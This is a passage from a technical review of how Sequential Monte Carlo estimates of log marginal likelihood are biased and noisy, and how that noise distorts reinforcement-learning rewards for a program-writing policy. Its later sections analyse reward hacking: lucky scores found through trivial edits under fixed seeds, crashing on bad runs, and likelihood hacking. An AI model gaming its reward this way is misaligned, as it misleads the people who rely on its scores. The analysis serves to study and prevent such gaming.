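The theorem also holds only in a limit, so it gives no guarantee for 500 particles and 100 observations. *Multilevel Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for Normalizing Constants* (2016) bounds the relative variance for finite N, once N exceeds a constant times the number of steps. The bound assumes that the unknowns lie in a bounded region, that the weights are bounded above and below, and that the moves mix well from every starting point. It suits sequences in which successive distributions get closer together. If the weights were equally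 uneven at all T steps, the bound would grow like T³/N, far above the T/N of the log-normal theorem. The 2016 theorem also doesn't give the values of the constants in its bound, so users can't choose the number of particles from it.

### Many unknowns and narrow posteriors

In a tempered sampler, the user or the software chooses the number of steps, and extra steps reduce the error. *Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* measures a problem's difficulty by the global barrier Λ, which is the standard deviation of the log-likelihood under each tempered distribution, integrated over the exponent λ from 0 to 1. Under the paper's idealised assumptions, the estimate from a sampler with N particles and T well-placed temperatures has a relative variance of about Λ²/(TN) when T is large.

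For three heads, the log-likelihood is 3 log p and its standard deviation at exponent λ is 3/(3λ + 1), so Λ is log 4, or 1.39. Ten well-placed temperatures with 500 particles would give a standard deviation of 0.018, down from 0.051 for a single jump. With one particle, ten temperatures reduce the bias from −1.61 to −0.10, close to the −0.09 given by the half-variance rule. The paper proves that, in general, the size of the bias of the one-particle log estimate approaches half the relative variance when the steps are small.

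Tempering helps even more when there are many unknowns. For example, twenty coins might have separate unknown biases and each land heads three times. The relative mean square of a weight is 16/7 for one coin and (16/7)^20, about 15 million, for all twenty. Importance sampling from the prior would need about 15 million particles to reduce the relative variance to 1. With 500 particles, a tempered sampler with twenty well-placed temperatures, perfect moves and resampling at each step would give a log estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.06 nats.

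*Error Bounds and Normalizing Constants for Sequential Monte Carlo in High Dimensions* (2011) analyses tempering with d steps for d independent unknowns. Each step raises the exponent by an amount proportional to 1/d, so a particle's log weight is a sum over d steps and d unknowns, divided by d. If the moves mix well, the d² terms are nearly independent and their sum fluctuates by roughly d. Dividing by d leaves a spread in the log weights that does not grow with d. The number of particles therefore does not have to grow with d, even without resampling. The work per particle still grows at least as d², because each of the d steps moves d unknowns.

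This result is optimistic because it assumes independent unknowns and moves that keep working as d increases. Unknowns in real posteriors are often strongly correlated, so simple random moves have to be small to be accepted.

A narrow posterior causes a similar problem even with one unknown. If a coin lands heads 5,000 times in 10,000 flips, the posterior for its bias has a standard deviation of 0.005. Only about ten of 500 draws from the uniform prior fall within two standard deviations of the peak. The relative variance per particle is about 55, which gives the log estimate a standard deviation of 0.33 and a bias of about −0.06. With three such coins at once, the estimate is worthless because the expected number of draws near the peak is 0.004.

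Tempering works well for narrow posteriors as long as the moves still mix well. For one unknown with a roughly normal posterior, each halving of the posterior's width adds about 1 to Λ, however narrow the posterior already is. Importance sampling would need twice as many particles after each halving.

### Heavy-tailed weights

The relative variance is a better guide to typical errors than to rare ones. With three heads and 500 particles, the normal approximation puts the chance of a relative error of 20% or more below 1 in 10,000. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, guarantees only that the chance is at most 6.4%. The normal figure is much closer to the truth for the coin, whose weights lie between 0 and 1. If the weights have no upper bound, Chebyshev's weaker guarantee may be the only one that is justified.

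*On the complexity of standard and waste-free SMC samplers* (2026) considers incremental weights with finite variance that are not sub-Gaussian, meaning that their extreme values are more common than a normal distribution would allow. With Chebyshev's inequality, the number of particles needed to keep the relative error of Z-hat below a set tolerance with probability 1 − η grows in proportion to 1/η, so reducing η from one in a thousand to one in a million takes a thousand times as many particles. Under a sub-Gaussian bound, it would take about twice as many. According to the paper, taking the median of several independent runs restores most of the better rate.

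Weights can have infinite variance in a proper model. Suppose a program draws a variance v uniformly between 0 and 1 and models one observation as normal with variance v. If the observation equals the normal's mean, the weight is 1/√(2πv). The mean of this weight, Z, is 0.798, but the mean of its square is infinite.

The half-variance rule would then give a bias of minus infinity, which is badly wrong. Every weight is at least 0.399, half of Z, so the log estimate is never more than 0.69 nats too low. A typical run with 500 draws is within a few per cent of Z. The infinite variance comes entirely from extremely rare overestimates, so it greatly overstates the error in a typical run.

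### Missed modes

Conversely, a run can look accurate when its estimate is far off. A mode is a region where the posterior is concentrated, and a posterior may have several. Suppose the likelihood is 1 on a region with prior probability 0.2, 1,000 on a much smaller region with prior probability 0.0005, and negligible elsewhere. The regions contribute 0.2 and 0.5 to Z, so Z is 0.7 and most of the posterior is in the small region.

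Importance sampling with 500 draws from the prior misses the small region in 78% of runs. Z-hat is then about 0.2, and its log is 1.25 nats too low. In another 19% of runs, exactly one draw lands in the region, and the log estimate is 1.14 nats too high. The log error therefore has two clusters and almost nothing near zero, so no normal curve describes it. The average log error is −0.70 nats, while the half-variance rule gives −1.02.

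A run that misses the small region shows no sign of the problem, because its draws contain no information about a region that none of them reached. About 100 of the 500 particles have equal weights and the rest have almost none, which is an adequate effective sample size. The standard deviation of the log estimate computed from these weights would be about 0.09 nats, but the actual error is 14 times as large.

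Tempering helps only if the particles can reach the small region. Particles spread out most easily at low exponents, but a region with prior probability 0.0005 is still hard to hit. If the moves are small and the likelihood between the two regions is negligible, a population that starts with no particle in the small region will probably end with none there. Automatic temperature selection does not help, because it relies on the same particles. Such a sampler does not forget its particles' starting positions, in the sense used in the log-normal theorem.

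Resampling can also lose a mode that the sampler had found. Maddison and colleagues describe resampling as greedy, since a particle it discards at one step might have had a large weight later. Suppose a hidden quantity has two possible values, A and B, and a filter has 50 particles on each. The first observation has likelihood 0.99 under A and 0.01 under B. If the resampling draws are independent, B keeps one particle on average, but it keeps none in 37% of runs. If the second observation has likelihood 0.0001 under A and 1 under B, the log estimate in those runs is 4.6 nats too low.

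A statistical model with a small, important mode will therefore usually score below its true log marginal likelihood. Repeating the run is a partial check. A large disagreement between runs is a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate. In the example above, ten independent runs would all miss the small region 8% of the time. In the earlier example, where the region had a prior probability of 1/10,000, all ten would miss it 61% of the time and return nearly identical wrong estimates.

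## Measurements against exactly known likelihoods

For some models a short calculation gives log Z exactly, so an experimenter can test SMC directly by running the sampler many times on the same data and subtracting the exact value from each log estimate. These errors show the bias and noise of the log estimates.

Many such tests use a linear Gaussian time-series model. In the simplest one, a hidden quantity x takes a random normal step at each time, and y is a noisy measurement of it:

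xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + vₜ,  yₜ = xₜ + wₜ

The step vₜ has variance τ² (the drift variance), and the measurement error wₜ has variance σ². With both variances fixed, only the hidden positions are unknown. Averaging over them gives Z, which time-series statisticians call the likelihood of τ² and σ².

Every distribution in this model is normal, so a mean and a variance completely describe what the data so far imply about the current position. The Kalman filter updates these two numbers after each observation. Suppose the starting position has mean 0 and variance 4, the drift variance is 0.01 and the measurement variance is 1.043. The first measurement then has a predicted mean of 0 and a predicted variance r of 4 + 0.01 + 1.043 = 5.053. If it turns out to be 1, the prediction error ε is 1 and the log density is −½(log 2π + log 5.053 + 1/5.053) = −1.83. The filter moves its mean 79% of the way to the measurement,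 its variance drops to 0.83, and it goes on to the next observation. The sum of these log densities is the exact answer:

log Z = −½ Σₜ [log 2π + log rₜ + εₜ²/rₜ]

Dahlin and Lindsten used this design for the 1,000 runs behind their normality test, in a study first released in 2013. Their hidden state shrank by half at each step and then received noise with a standard deviation of 1, while their measurements had an error of only 0.1. Such precise measurements make the weights uneven, because even when an observation is exactly as predicted, only about one particle in six lands within 0.2 of it. The model does, however, forget its past quickly. Each run used 1,000 particles on a series of 250 steps. The histogram of the errors looked roughly normal, but they gave no figures for its centre or width.

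### Bias and noise at five parameter values

In January 2026, Kitagawa published a drifting-quantity experiment with a measurement variance of 1.043 and five drift variances, with 100 runs at each drift variance for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 particles. At a drift variance of 0.015, the standard deviation of the log estimate fell from 1.03 nats with 1,000 particles to 0.45 with 10,000 and 0.16 with 100,000.

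In theory, using 100 times as many particles cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 10. The measured factor was 6.3 at a drift variance of 0.015 and 3.5 at 0.005. The earlier estimate that a standard deviation of 0.1 nats would take about 140,000 particles at a drift variance of 0.010 is therefore too low. It was extrapolated from the runs with 1,000 particles. Extrapolating from the runs with 100,000, where the standard deviation was still 0.22 nats, gives about 480,000.

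The noise was also larger at small drift variances. With 1,000 particles, the standard deviation was 1.31 nats at 0.005 and 0.89 at 0.025. This fits the role of forgetting in the theory, because a particle in a poor position stays there longer when the hidden quantity moves slowly.

The table shows the measured bias, which is Kitagawa's mean log estimate minus the Kalman value. The number in brackets is the bias that the half-variance rule predicts, which is minus half the measured variance. All values are in nats.

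| Particles | τ² = 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.60 (−0.86) | −0.91 (−0.70) | −0.60 (−0.53) | −0.77 (−0.45) | −0.75 (−0.39) |
| 10,000 | −0.40 (−0.33) | −0.20 (−0.16) | −0.18 (−0.10) | −0.26 (−0.07) | −0.23 (−0.07) |
| 100,000 | +0.14 (−0.07) | +0.04 (−0.02) | −0.07 (−0.01) | −0.14 (−0.01) | −0.18 (−0.01) |

Kitagawa's table has two errors. The first two blocks are both labelled 10⁴, but the first must be for 1,000 particles, the smallest number in his experiments. The table also gives a variance of 0.2821 for 100,000 particles at 0.020, next to a standard deviation of 0.1680. The square of 0.1680 is 0.0282, so the decimal point in the variance is misplaced.

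With 1,000 and 10,000 particles, the rule predicts the correct sign of the bias in all ten cases and roughly the correct size in about half of them. At 0.010 with 1,000 particles, the measured bias is −0.91 and the predicted bias is −0.70, a difference within the sampling error of 100 runs. But the measured bias is larger in magnitude than predicted in all ten cases, and by more than 2.5 standard errors in five of them.

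Skewness could explain some of this. The rule is exact when the log estimate is normally distributed, but if a few rare runs are far too high, the typical run must be lower than the rule predicts because Z-hat is unbiased. That might explain the −1.60 at 0.005, but it can't plausibly explain the −0.26 at 0.020 with 10,000 particles, where the standard deviation is only 0.37 and the skew would have to be enormous.

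The results with 100,000 particles rule out Jensen's inequality as the whole explanation. At 0.025, the mean is 0.18 nats below the exact value, with a standard error of 0.013, while the rule predicts a gap of 0.01. At 0.005, the mean is 0.14 nats (3.7 standard errors) above the exact value, although Jensen's inequality allows only a downward bias.

Kitagawa does not explain these departures. The particle filter and the Kalman filter may have computed slightly different quantities, for example because they used different starting distributions. At 0.020 and 0.025, adding back half the variance leaves a gap of 0.13 to 0.19 nats with both 10,000 and 100,000 particles. A mismatch between the programs would leave a gap like this, whereas an error due to too few particles should have shrunk as the number of particles grew. The results at 0.005 fit this explanation less well, since the gap there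 changes from −0.07 to +0.21.

### A near-tie that changes order

The exact log-likelihood is −748.66 for a drift variance of 0.015 and −748.72 for 0.010, a difference of only 0.06 nats. Kitagawa's mean estimate is also higher for 0.015 with 1,000 particles (by 0.37 nats) and with 10,000 (by 0.08), but with 100,000 particles it is higher for 0.010 (by 0.05).

The bias partly explains the exaggerated lead with 1,000 particles. The log estimate is noisier at 0.010, so taking the logarithm biases it further downward there. By the half-variance rule, this effect alone would add 0.17 nats to the lead of 0.015 over 0.010. The reversal with 100,000 particles comes instead from the unexplained offsets, which raise the estimate at 0.010 and lower it at 0.015. The resulting difference is about four standard errors from the true one.

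If the errors are independent and normal, with Kitagawa's means and variances, and each value is run once, 0.015 would get the higher likelihood estimate about 59% of the time with 1,000 particles, 54% with 10,000 and 43% with 100,000. Even if the mean errors were zero, each value would need about 80 runs of 100,000 particles for the true difference to be twice the standard error of its estimate.

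Choosing the wrong one of these two values makes almost no difference, because 0.06 nats is a factor of only 1.06 in probability. Larger differences are much easier to detect. The exact values at 0.005 and 0.015 are 2.42 nats apart, and under the same assumptions single runs with 1,000 particles would rank them correctly about 98% of the time. The bias helps here because it is a full nat worse at 0.005, which is the worse model. It would hurt if the better model had the noisier estimate.

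### Jagged curves and inflated maxima

In a second study, dated July 2026, Kitagawa examined the whole curve of log-likelihood against drift variance. His test series had 500 observations and three sudden jumps in level. He used the same sequence of random numbers at every drift variance, a common way to make errors at neighbouring values cancel. The estimated curve was still jagged, even with a million particles. It was slightly smoother when the filter resampled only when the effective sample size was low than when it resampled at every step.

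Sharing the random numbers does not smooth the curve, because the particles are resampled. A tiny change in the drift variance changes the weights slightly, which can make a random draw select a different particle. The copies then follow different paths, and the two runs diverge.

Kitagawa averaged 100 runs at each drift variance, using 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 particles, and the downward bias was clearly visible. When he added half the estimated variance to the averaged curve, the result lay almost on top of the exact curve. The agreement is better than in the January table, but he shows it only as a plot, and an offset of 0.1 or 0.2 nats would be hard to see on a curve that spans several nats.

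He also measured the error from searching the jagged curve of estimates for its highest point. For each particle number, he evaluated about 1,000 drift variances, kept the largest log estimate, and repeated the search ten times. The exact maximum is −747.92. With 1,000 particles, the ten maxima averaged −744.26, which is 3.7 nats too high, although the estimates at any one drift variance are too low on average. The maxima were too high because the search favored estimates with upward errors. The excess fell to 1.9 nats with 10,000 particles, 0.8 with 100,000 and 0.2 with a million.

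### A filter without random numbers

The July study proposes a deterministic alternative for small models, the non-Gaussian filter, which Kitagawa first published in 1987. It divides the range of the hidden state into k intervals and stores a probability density for each one. To predict the next state, it spreads each interval's probability according to the model's dynamics. It then multiplies each interval's probability by the likelihood of the new observation. The sum of these products is the predictive density of that observation, and adding up the logarithms of the predictive densities for all observations gives an estimate of log Z. The grid moves with the state, so it only has to cover the region where the state is likely to be.

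Holding the density constant within each interval still causes an error, but the error is the same in every run and the resulting curve is smooth. On the 500-observation series, 400 intervals gave a maximum of −747.9192, which agrees with the finest grid to within 0.0002 nats. One evaluation took 0.16 seconds. A particle filter with a million particles took 137 seconds, and the maximum found by searching over its estimates was still 0.2 nats too high.

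Kitagawa then tested models that have no Kalman solution. One is a standard nonlinear test with 100 observations, in which the measurement depends on the square of the hidden state and so does not reveal its sign. The other two track a moving target from 100 radar readings of distance and angle, one with a two-dimensional state (position) and the other with a four-dimensional state (position and velocity). The table gives the maximum log-likelihood from the finest grid he reports for each model, and the average maximum from ten searches with the particle filter.

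| Model | Grid | 1,000 particles | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting quantity | −747.92 | −744.26 | −746.05 | −747.10 | −747.71 |
| Nonlinear | −280.43 | −279.94 | −280.25 | −280.37 | −280.43 |
| Radar, two dimensions | −227.07 | −226.46 | −227.34 | −227.55 | −227.61 |
| Radar, four dimensions | −143.70 | −145.26 | −144.39 | −145.31 | −145.84 |

On the nonlinear model, the two methods converge to the same number, which is good evidence that both are right, since they make different kinds of error. On the radar models, they still disagree with a million particles, by 0.54 nats in two dimensions and 2.15 in four, and the ten particle-filter maxima had standard deviations of only 0.01 and 0.16, respectively.

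No exact value exists to settle the disagreement. Ordinary particle noise is an unlikely cause, because under the log-normal theory a downward bias of 2.15 nats would come with a standard deviation of about 2.1 nats in single runs. Searching for a maximum should also raise the particle filter's figures, but they are below the grid's. The grid's figures are also uncertain in four dimensions, because Kitagawa refined the grid from 50 to 200 intervals for each position coordinate but kept 25 for each velocity coordinate. The apparent convergence therefore does not show that 25 velocity intervals are enough.

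Computing time also limits the method, as it does any grid in many dimensions. Doubling the number of intervals quadruples the time even for a one-dimensional state. One evaluation on the finest four-dimensional grid took 30 minutes, compared with 49 seconds using a million particles. Kitagawa considers the grid method practical up to about four dimensions, which would exclude many of the models that a policy could write.

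### Tempered samplers with fixed unknowns

Kitagawa's measurements of particle filters carry over only indirectly to tempered samplers such as PyMC's, whose accuracy also depends on their moves.

*Bayesian model comparison with un-normalised likelihoods* (2015) isolates the effect of the moves in a model where the exact posterior is available at every stage of SMC, so the experimenters could replace the moves with perfect draws. They observed no bias in the log estimate when the weights were computed correctly. When the weights were themselves biased estimates, the errors accumulated from stage to stage, and using perfect draws substantially reduced the accumulated bias. The bias was small compared with the final standard deviation of the runs with random weights, which was about 0.4 nats.

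A more recent paper, *Nested Slice Sampling* (Yallup, Kroupa and Handley, 2026), tests adaptive tempered SMC with 1,000 particles as a baseline for a rival method. Two of its test problems are mixtures of normal distributions with a known log Z. The table shows the mean and spread over five runs. "Random walk" moves propose small random steps, while Hamiltonian moves use the slope of the log density to travel further.

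| Problem | Exact log Z | SMC, random walk | SMC, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 unknowns, 40 modes | −9.21 | −9.21 ± 0.01 | −9.22 ± 0.06 |
| 10 unknowns, 5 modes | −46.05 | −47.93 ± 1.33 | −46.13 ± 0.46 |

Estimates of the log marginal likelihood were accurate for the target with forty modes in two dimensions, because 1,000 draws from the prior can cover two dimensions well. In ten dimensions, the random-walk sampler's estimates were on average 1.9 nats too low. Yallup and colleagues attribute most of the error in their SMC runs to moves that fail to explore the whole distribution, and consider the ordinary statistical error with 1,000 particles negligible by comparison. Five runs are too few to test the half-variance rule, but they show that the choice of moves can matter more than the number of particles.

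The same paper has results for real datasets, where no exact value is available. For EightSchools, a small hierarchical model with ten unknowns, both SMC versions and the rival method agreed to within 0.05 nats. For RadonIndiana, which has 97 unknowns, the random-walk sampler averaged −3,034 with a spread of 376, while the Hamiltonian sampler averaged −2,597 with a spread of 9. The spread of 376 is a clear sign that the random-walk estimate is unreliable. But on an artificial funnel-shaped problem with ten unknowns, the random-walk sampler returned −63.56 with a spread of 0.17 and the rival method returned −62.34 with a spread of 0.10, so at least one of them is consistently wrong despite its small spread.

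### Reference values that are themselves estimates

When there is no formula for log Z, researchers often use an estimate from a much longer run as the reference value. Karamanis and Seljak (2024), in *Persistent Sampling*, measured the squared error of log Z over 200 runs of tempered SMC with 32 to 256 particles. Their reference value came from 200 further SMC runs with 16,384 particles each and very small temperature steps. *Tuning Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers via Greedy Incremental Divergence Minimization* (2025) also uses a large-budget run as ground truth.

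Using a long run as the reference can show that a short run is noisy. On a hierarchical model with 31 unknowns, Karamanis and Seljak found that the error of standard SMC barely fell even when each particle made 400 moves per stage. But if the long run misses the same mode as the short runs, the measured error is close to zero even though all the estimates leave out that mode.

An exact formula removes this problem but restricts the test to unusually convenient models. In a linear Gaussian model, the posterior over the hidden states always has a single peak, so the sampler cannot miss a second one. The mixtures have many peaks, but their designers know where the peaks are. A policy that writes its own programs is not restricted to such models, so the errors measured on these test problems do not bound the error on a program it might write.

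## What theory predicts when a policy maximises the estimate

During training, the policy receives one noisy SMC score for each program it writes. The programs it learns to favour depend on how the training rule combines these scores, and under some common rules the noise leads it to favour the wrong ones. Numerical examples below without a named source are illustrations, not experimental results.

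### Each program's mean reward

Let P(m) be the probability that the policy writes program m, and let R be the reward from one SMC run on it. Let r(m) be the mean of R over all possible runs on m. This is the conditional mean of the reward given the program. The policy's expected reward is

J = Σₘ P(m) r(m)

Policy gradient training estimates the slope of J. It samples a program, runs SMC once and multiplies R by the gradient of log P(m). Averaging over SMC runs replaces R with r(m), and averaging over programs then gives

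Σₘ P(m) r(m) ∇log P(m) = Σₘ r(m) ∇P(m) = ∇J

So the average update is the same as if every program received exactly its mean reward.

Subtracting the group's mean reward barely changes this result. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the expected advantage is then (G − 1)/G times the true advantage, where G is the number of outputs in the group. The factor appears because the mean includes each output's own reward. It is the same for every program, and with 160 programs per prompt it is 0.994.

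Noise with a mean of zero slows learning but does not change the training goal. Suppose a group has 80 copies each of two programs whose true rewards differ by 0.2 nats, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 nat. The difference between the two average rewards has a standard error of 0.16, so one group is weak evidence of which program is better. Over 100 groups, the standard error falls to 0.016 and the difference is clear.

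Subtracting the group mean does not remove a bias that differs between programs. This bias changes how r(m) ranks programs, and more training makes the policy follow the wrong ranking more closely.

### A preference for models that are easy to sample

The log estimate has a bias that differs between programs. By the half-variance rule, the mean reward is roughly

r(m) ≈ log Z(m) − s²(m)/2

where s²(m) is the variance of the log estimate for program m. One unit of variance costs a program half a nat.

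If two models have the same Z but their log estimates have variances of 0.2 and 2, their mean rewards are 0.1 and 1.0 nats below log Z. The model that is easier to sample therefore earns 0.9 nats more on average, and the other would need a Z about 2.5 times as large to match it. A policy trained only to maximise expected reward would eventually write the easier model every time, because the objective doesn't reward keeping both.

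More particles reduce the lead because variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. Four times as many would cut it from 0.9 to about 0.23 nats. For the honest coin program with 500 particles, the bias is negligible, at about 0.001 nats.

The preference is harmless when two programs define the same model. If one of them averages out an unknown with algebra instead of leaving it to the sampler, Z stays the same and the estimate is less noisy, so the higher reward goes to the program that is better to use. But when the programs define different models, the one that explains the data better can lose because its estimate is noisier. This can happen to a model with a hidden state at every time step, which will usually have a noisier estimate than one without hidden states. In Kitagawa's runs with 1,000 particles and a drift variance of 0.010, the average log estimate was 0.91 nats too low. A rival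 model with no unknowns and a true log Z half a nat lower than Kitagawa's would have scored higher on average.

The marginal likelihood already accounts for a model's flexibility. The extra penalty looks a little like Occam's razor, but it depends on the sampler and the number of particles, so improving the sampler's moves would change it.

Apart from small exceptions with adaptive samplers, the mean log estimate does not exceed log Z, so a policy cannot gain from noise on average. A program can raise its mean reward only by raising Z, legitimately or by likelihood hacking, or by making its estimate less noisy.

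### Picking the best of many runs

The preference can reverse if the highest score decides the outcome. Suppose each of the two models above is run K times, and only its best log estimate counts. If the log errors are normal, the average best score is

log Z − s²/2 + κs

where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.03 for four and about 2.7 for 160. The table shows the average best score minus the true log Z, in nats.

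| Runs of each model (K) | Log variance 0.2 | Log variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 160 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

With four runs of each model, the noisier one is slightly ahead. With 160 runs of each, it leads by 1.7 nats, although the two models are equally good. The gain from selection grows with K, while the penalty for noise grows with the variance but does not depend on K.

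The normal approximation is least reliable in the tails, which matter most here. Unbiasedness gives a cruder bound that holds for any distribution of the estimate. The largest of K values of Z-hat/Z cannot exceed their sum, which has mean K. By Jensen's inequality, the largest log estimate therefore exceeds log Z by at most log K nats on average, or 5.1 nats for 160 runs.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) describes it as an upward bias in the observed performance of the top-scoring candidate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality, which applies because the maximum is a convex function.

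Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, trace the winner's curse through several fields. Animal breeders have long known that the offspring of the parents with the best measurements fall back toward the average. Decision theorists described an "optimizer's curse" in 1984 and 2006, and companies meet the same problem when they launch the website change that did best in a trial. Hu and Tang also treat the over-optimisation of learned reward models as a related problem.

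Their formula shows when the curse matters. If the candidates' true values have standard deviation d and every measurement has noise of standard deviation s, the best-measured candidate is overstated on average by

κ s² / √(d² + s²)

With 160 candidates, d = 0.5 and s = 1, the winner appears to be 3.0 nats better than the average candidate but is only 0.6 nats better. With s = 0.05, roughly the noise of the honest coin program after three heads, the estimate overstates the winner's advantage by 0.01 nats.

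Hu and Tang also measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test questions. In a pre-registered study, the final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The formula does not cover reusing the same questions every round, as these loops did, so the results support the general pattern more than the exact formula.

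A rule that accepts only apparent improvements overstates gains more when most candidates are bad. When it accepts a candidate that is truly worse than the current choice by one standard deviation of the noise, the measured gain is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. Hu and Tang prove that if all candidates are equally harmful and each round uses fresh test questions, a keep-the-best loop gets steadily worse even though every accepted change has a measured gain.

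*Valuing Winners* points out that an inflated score does no harm to decision makers who care only about choosing well, provided the right candidate wins. When all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, the one with the highest estimate is still the best guess. SMC scores are not equally noisy, because some programs are much harder to sample than others.

Ordinary policy gradient training uses every sample and never takes a maximum, so the conditional-mean argument applies and the policy favours low-variance models. A lucky score makes the policy generate a program more often, but fresh SMC runs then rescore the program and correct the error. Selection occurs when an experimenter reports the best-scoring program from a whole run, or when a trainer keeps only the top program in each group and trains the policy to imitate it.

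Luck also enters r(m) if the reward is stored and reused or the random seed is fixed. r(m) is then a single permanent score for each program instead of an average over runs. Trivial edits, such as adding an unused random variable, can change the sequence of random numbers and produce a new score for the same model. A policy that tries thousands of such variants can therefore raise its reward by finding a lucky score, without changing the model.

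### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

When GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, noise increases that standard deviation, which shrinks the signal. Suppose half of a large group is one program and half is another, with a true gap of 0.2 nats. Without noise, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the average advantages of the two programs differ by 2. With noise of 0.1 nats they differ by 1.4, and with noise of 1 nat by only 0.2. Without the division, they would differ by 0.2 in all three cases.

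If every group shrank equally, a larger learning rate would make up for it. But the division also scales up the noise in groups of equally good programs, which gives those groups more influence than their rewards justify.

Noise can also change where training ends if a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, study right-or-wrong rewards that are flipped at random. If wrong answers pass with probability a and right answers fail with probability b, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by 1 − a − b instead of 1. The noise reduces this difference but not the penalty. They prove that training still improves on the starting policy but settles at a lower success rate than with clean rewards.

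In their recursion, with a penalty weight of 1 and clean rewards, training raises the success rate from 50% to nearly 100%. If the rewards for 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers are flipped, the success rate settles at about 78%. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the flip rates and correct for them, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. SMC errors are continuous and have no flip rates, so this correction does not transfer directly. Karwowski and colleagues do not use a penalty like the one in this recursion.

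#### Overconfidence from normalised log scores

The division can change the goal even when the rewards contain no SMC noise. Bereket and Leskovec trained policies to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with the log-probability of the observed outcome as the reward. This is close to the coin problem with a single flip. All predictions in a group are scored against the same random outcome.

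Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.7 and the policy's predictions cluster around 0.8. Raising a prediction by a small amount e increases the log reward by e/0.8 after heads and lowers it by e/0.2 after tails. The average effect is e(0.7/0.8 − 0.3/0.2) = −0.625e, so ordinary training moves the predictions back toward 0.7.

The spread of rewards within the group is also four times larger after tails, for the same reason. Dividing by this spread removes the extra severity of the penalty for tails, so heads and tails push the predictions equally hard in opposite directions. Heads are more common, so the average push is upward, in proportion to 0.7 − 0.3. This is true wherever the predictions cluster, so they drift to the highest value allowed.

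Bereket and Leskovec observed this drift. In their synthetic test, the outcomes came in 20 categories with known probabilities, and the policy could predict any whole percentage from 1 to 99. With the division, GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest available value when the true probability was below one half, and to the highest when it was above. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.24 with the division and 0.002 without it. For Qwen3-4B, trained to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the gap was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

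According to *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, the division leaves the target unchanged only if the rewards have the same spread under every possible outcome. Otherwise it may sharpen the forecast into overconfidence, flatten it or move probability between outcomes, depending on the current policy. The paper's training method still subtracts the mean but omits the division.

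#### Very small groups

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when each prompt has two outputs, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The policy then learns which program gets the higher reward more often, regardless of the margin. Of the two models above with equal Z, the low-variance one gets the higher reward in about 73% of pairs.

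Counting wins can also favour the program with the lower mean reward. Suppose one program scores −1 in 90% of runs and −21 in the rest, perhaps because the sampler sometimes misses a mode, while another always scores −2. The first program wins 90% of pairs, but its mean reward is −3, so mean-centred training favours the second.

Among larger groups, the distortion does not shrink steadily with group size. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* tests this with a bonus for varied answers. With groups of four, the division moved the predicted end point of training from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained nine-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695. The rewards in that experiment depend on the rest of the group, so the results do not show how large the effect would be for SMC scores.

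### Clipped rewards and failed runs

Clipping replaces the reward R with a limit whenever R goes past it, so the policy maximises the mean of the clipped reward. Karwowski and colleagues cap rewards at +20 nats to keep training stable. The cap cannot affect a proper coin program, whose log estimate is never above zero, but it limits what a program can gain by hacking. With continuous data, the same cap could hide real differences, because two proper models with log marginal likelihoods of 25 and 40 would both receive about 20.

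A lower limit has a larger effect, because log estimates can be far too low. Some samplers can even return an estimate of Z that is exactly zero. *Variance bounds and robust tuning for pseudo-marginal Metropolis–Hastings algorithms* (Sherlock, 2024) gives a simple example, in which the model is a random process observed exactly at several times. For each interval between observations, the algorithm runs n simulations and counts how many land on the next observation. If all of them miss in even one interval, the estimate of Z is zero and its log is minus infinity. The estimate of Z is still unbiased, but the mean log estimate is minus infinity for any n.

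With ten intervals, 100 simulations in each, and a 5% chance that a simulation hits, about 6% of runs return zero, and the others have an average log estimate of about −31. A floor of −50 makes the mean reward about 1 nat lower than this average, while a floor of −1,000 makes it 56 nats lower. The model's ranking against its rivals then depends mostly on the floor, which was chosen to avoid a numerical error.

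The alternative is to leave failed runs out, as Karwowski and colleagues do with programs that do not execute. This has the same effect as giving those runs the group's average reward, so the policy has no direct incentive to avoid failure. If a program fails in half its runs, training pushes the policy half as strongly toward it when its other scores are above average, or away from it when they are below.

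Dropping failed runs causes a worse problem when failure is correlated with the score, because a program can then raise its mean reward by crashing in the runs that would have scored badly. Suppose a program's log estimate is −1 in 80% of runs and −10 in the rest, so its mean is −2.8. A rival that always scores −2 should rank higher. But if the sampler crashes in exactly the runs that would have returned −10, the first program's remaining runs average −1 and it ranks above the rival.

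GRPO and PPO also clip the size of each policy update, which is different from clipping the reward. Bereket and Leskovec found no systematic bias from clipping the updates in their experiments, even with tight limits.

### When an unbiased estimate is enough

There is a well-known algorithm in which noise of this kind does not change the answer at all. Metropolis–Hastings is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that explores a set of candidates, here programs, by proposing a new one and deciding at random whether to move to it. If the proposals are symmetric, it moves from m to m′ with probability

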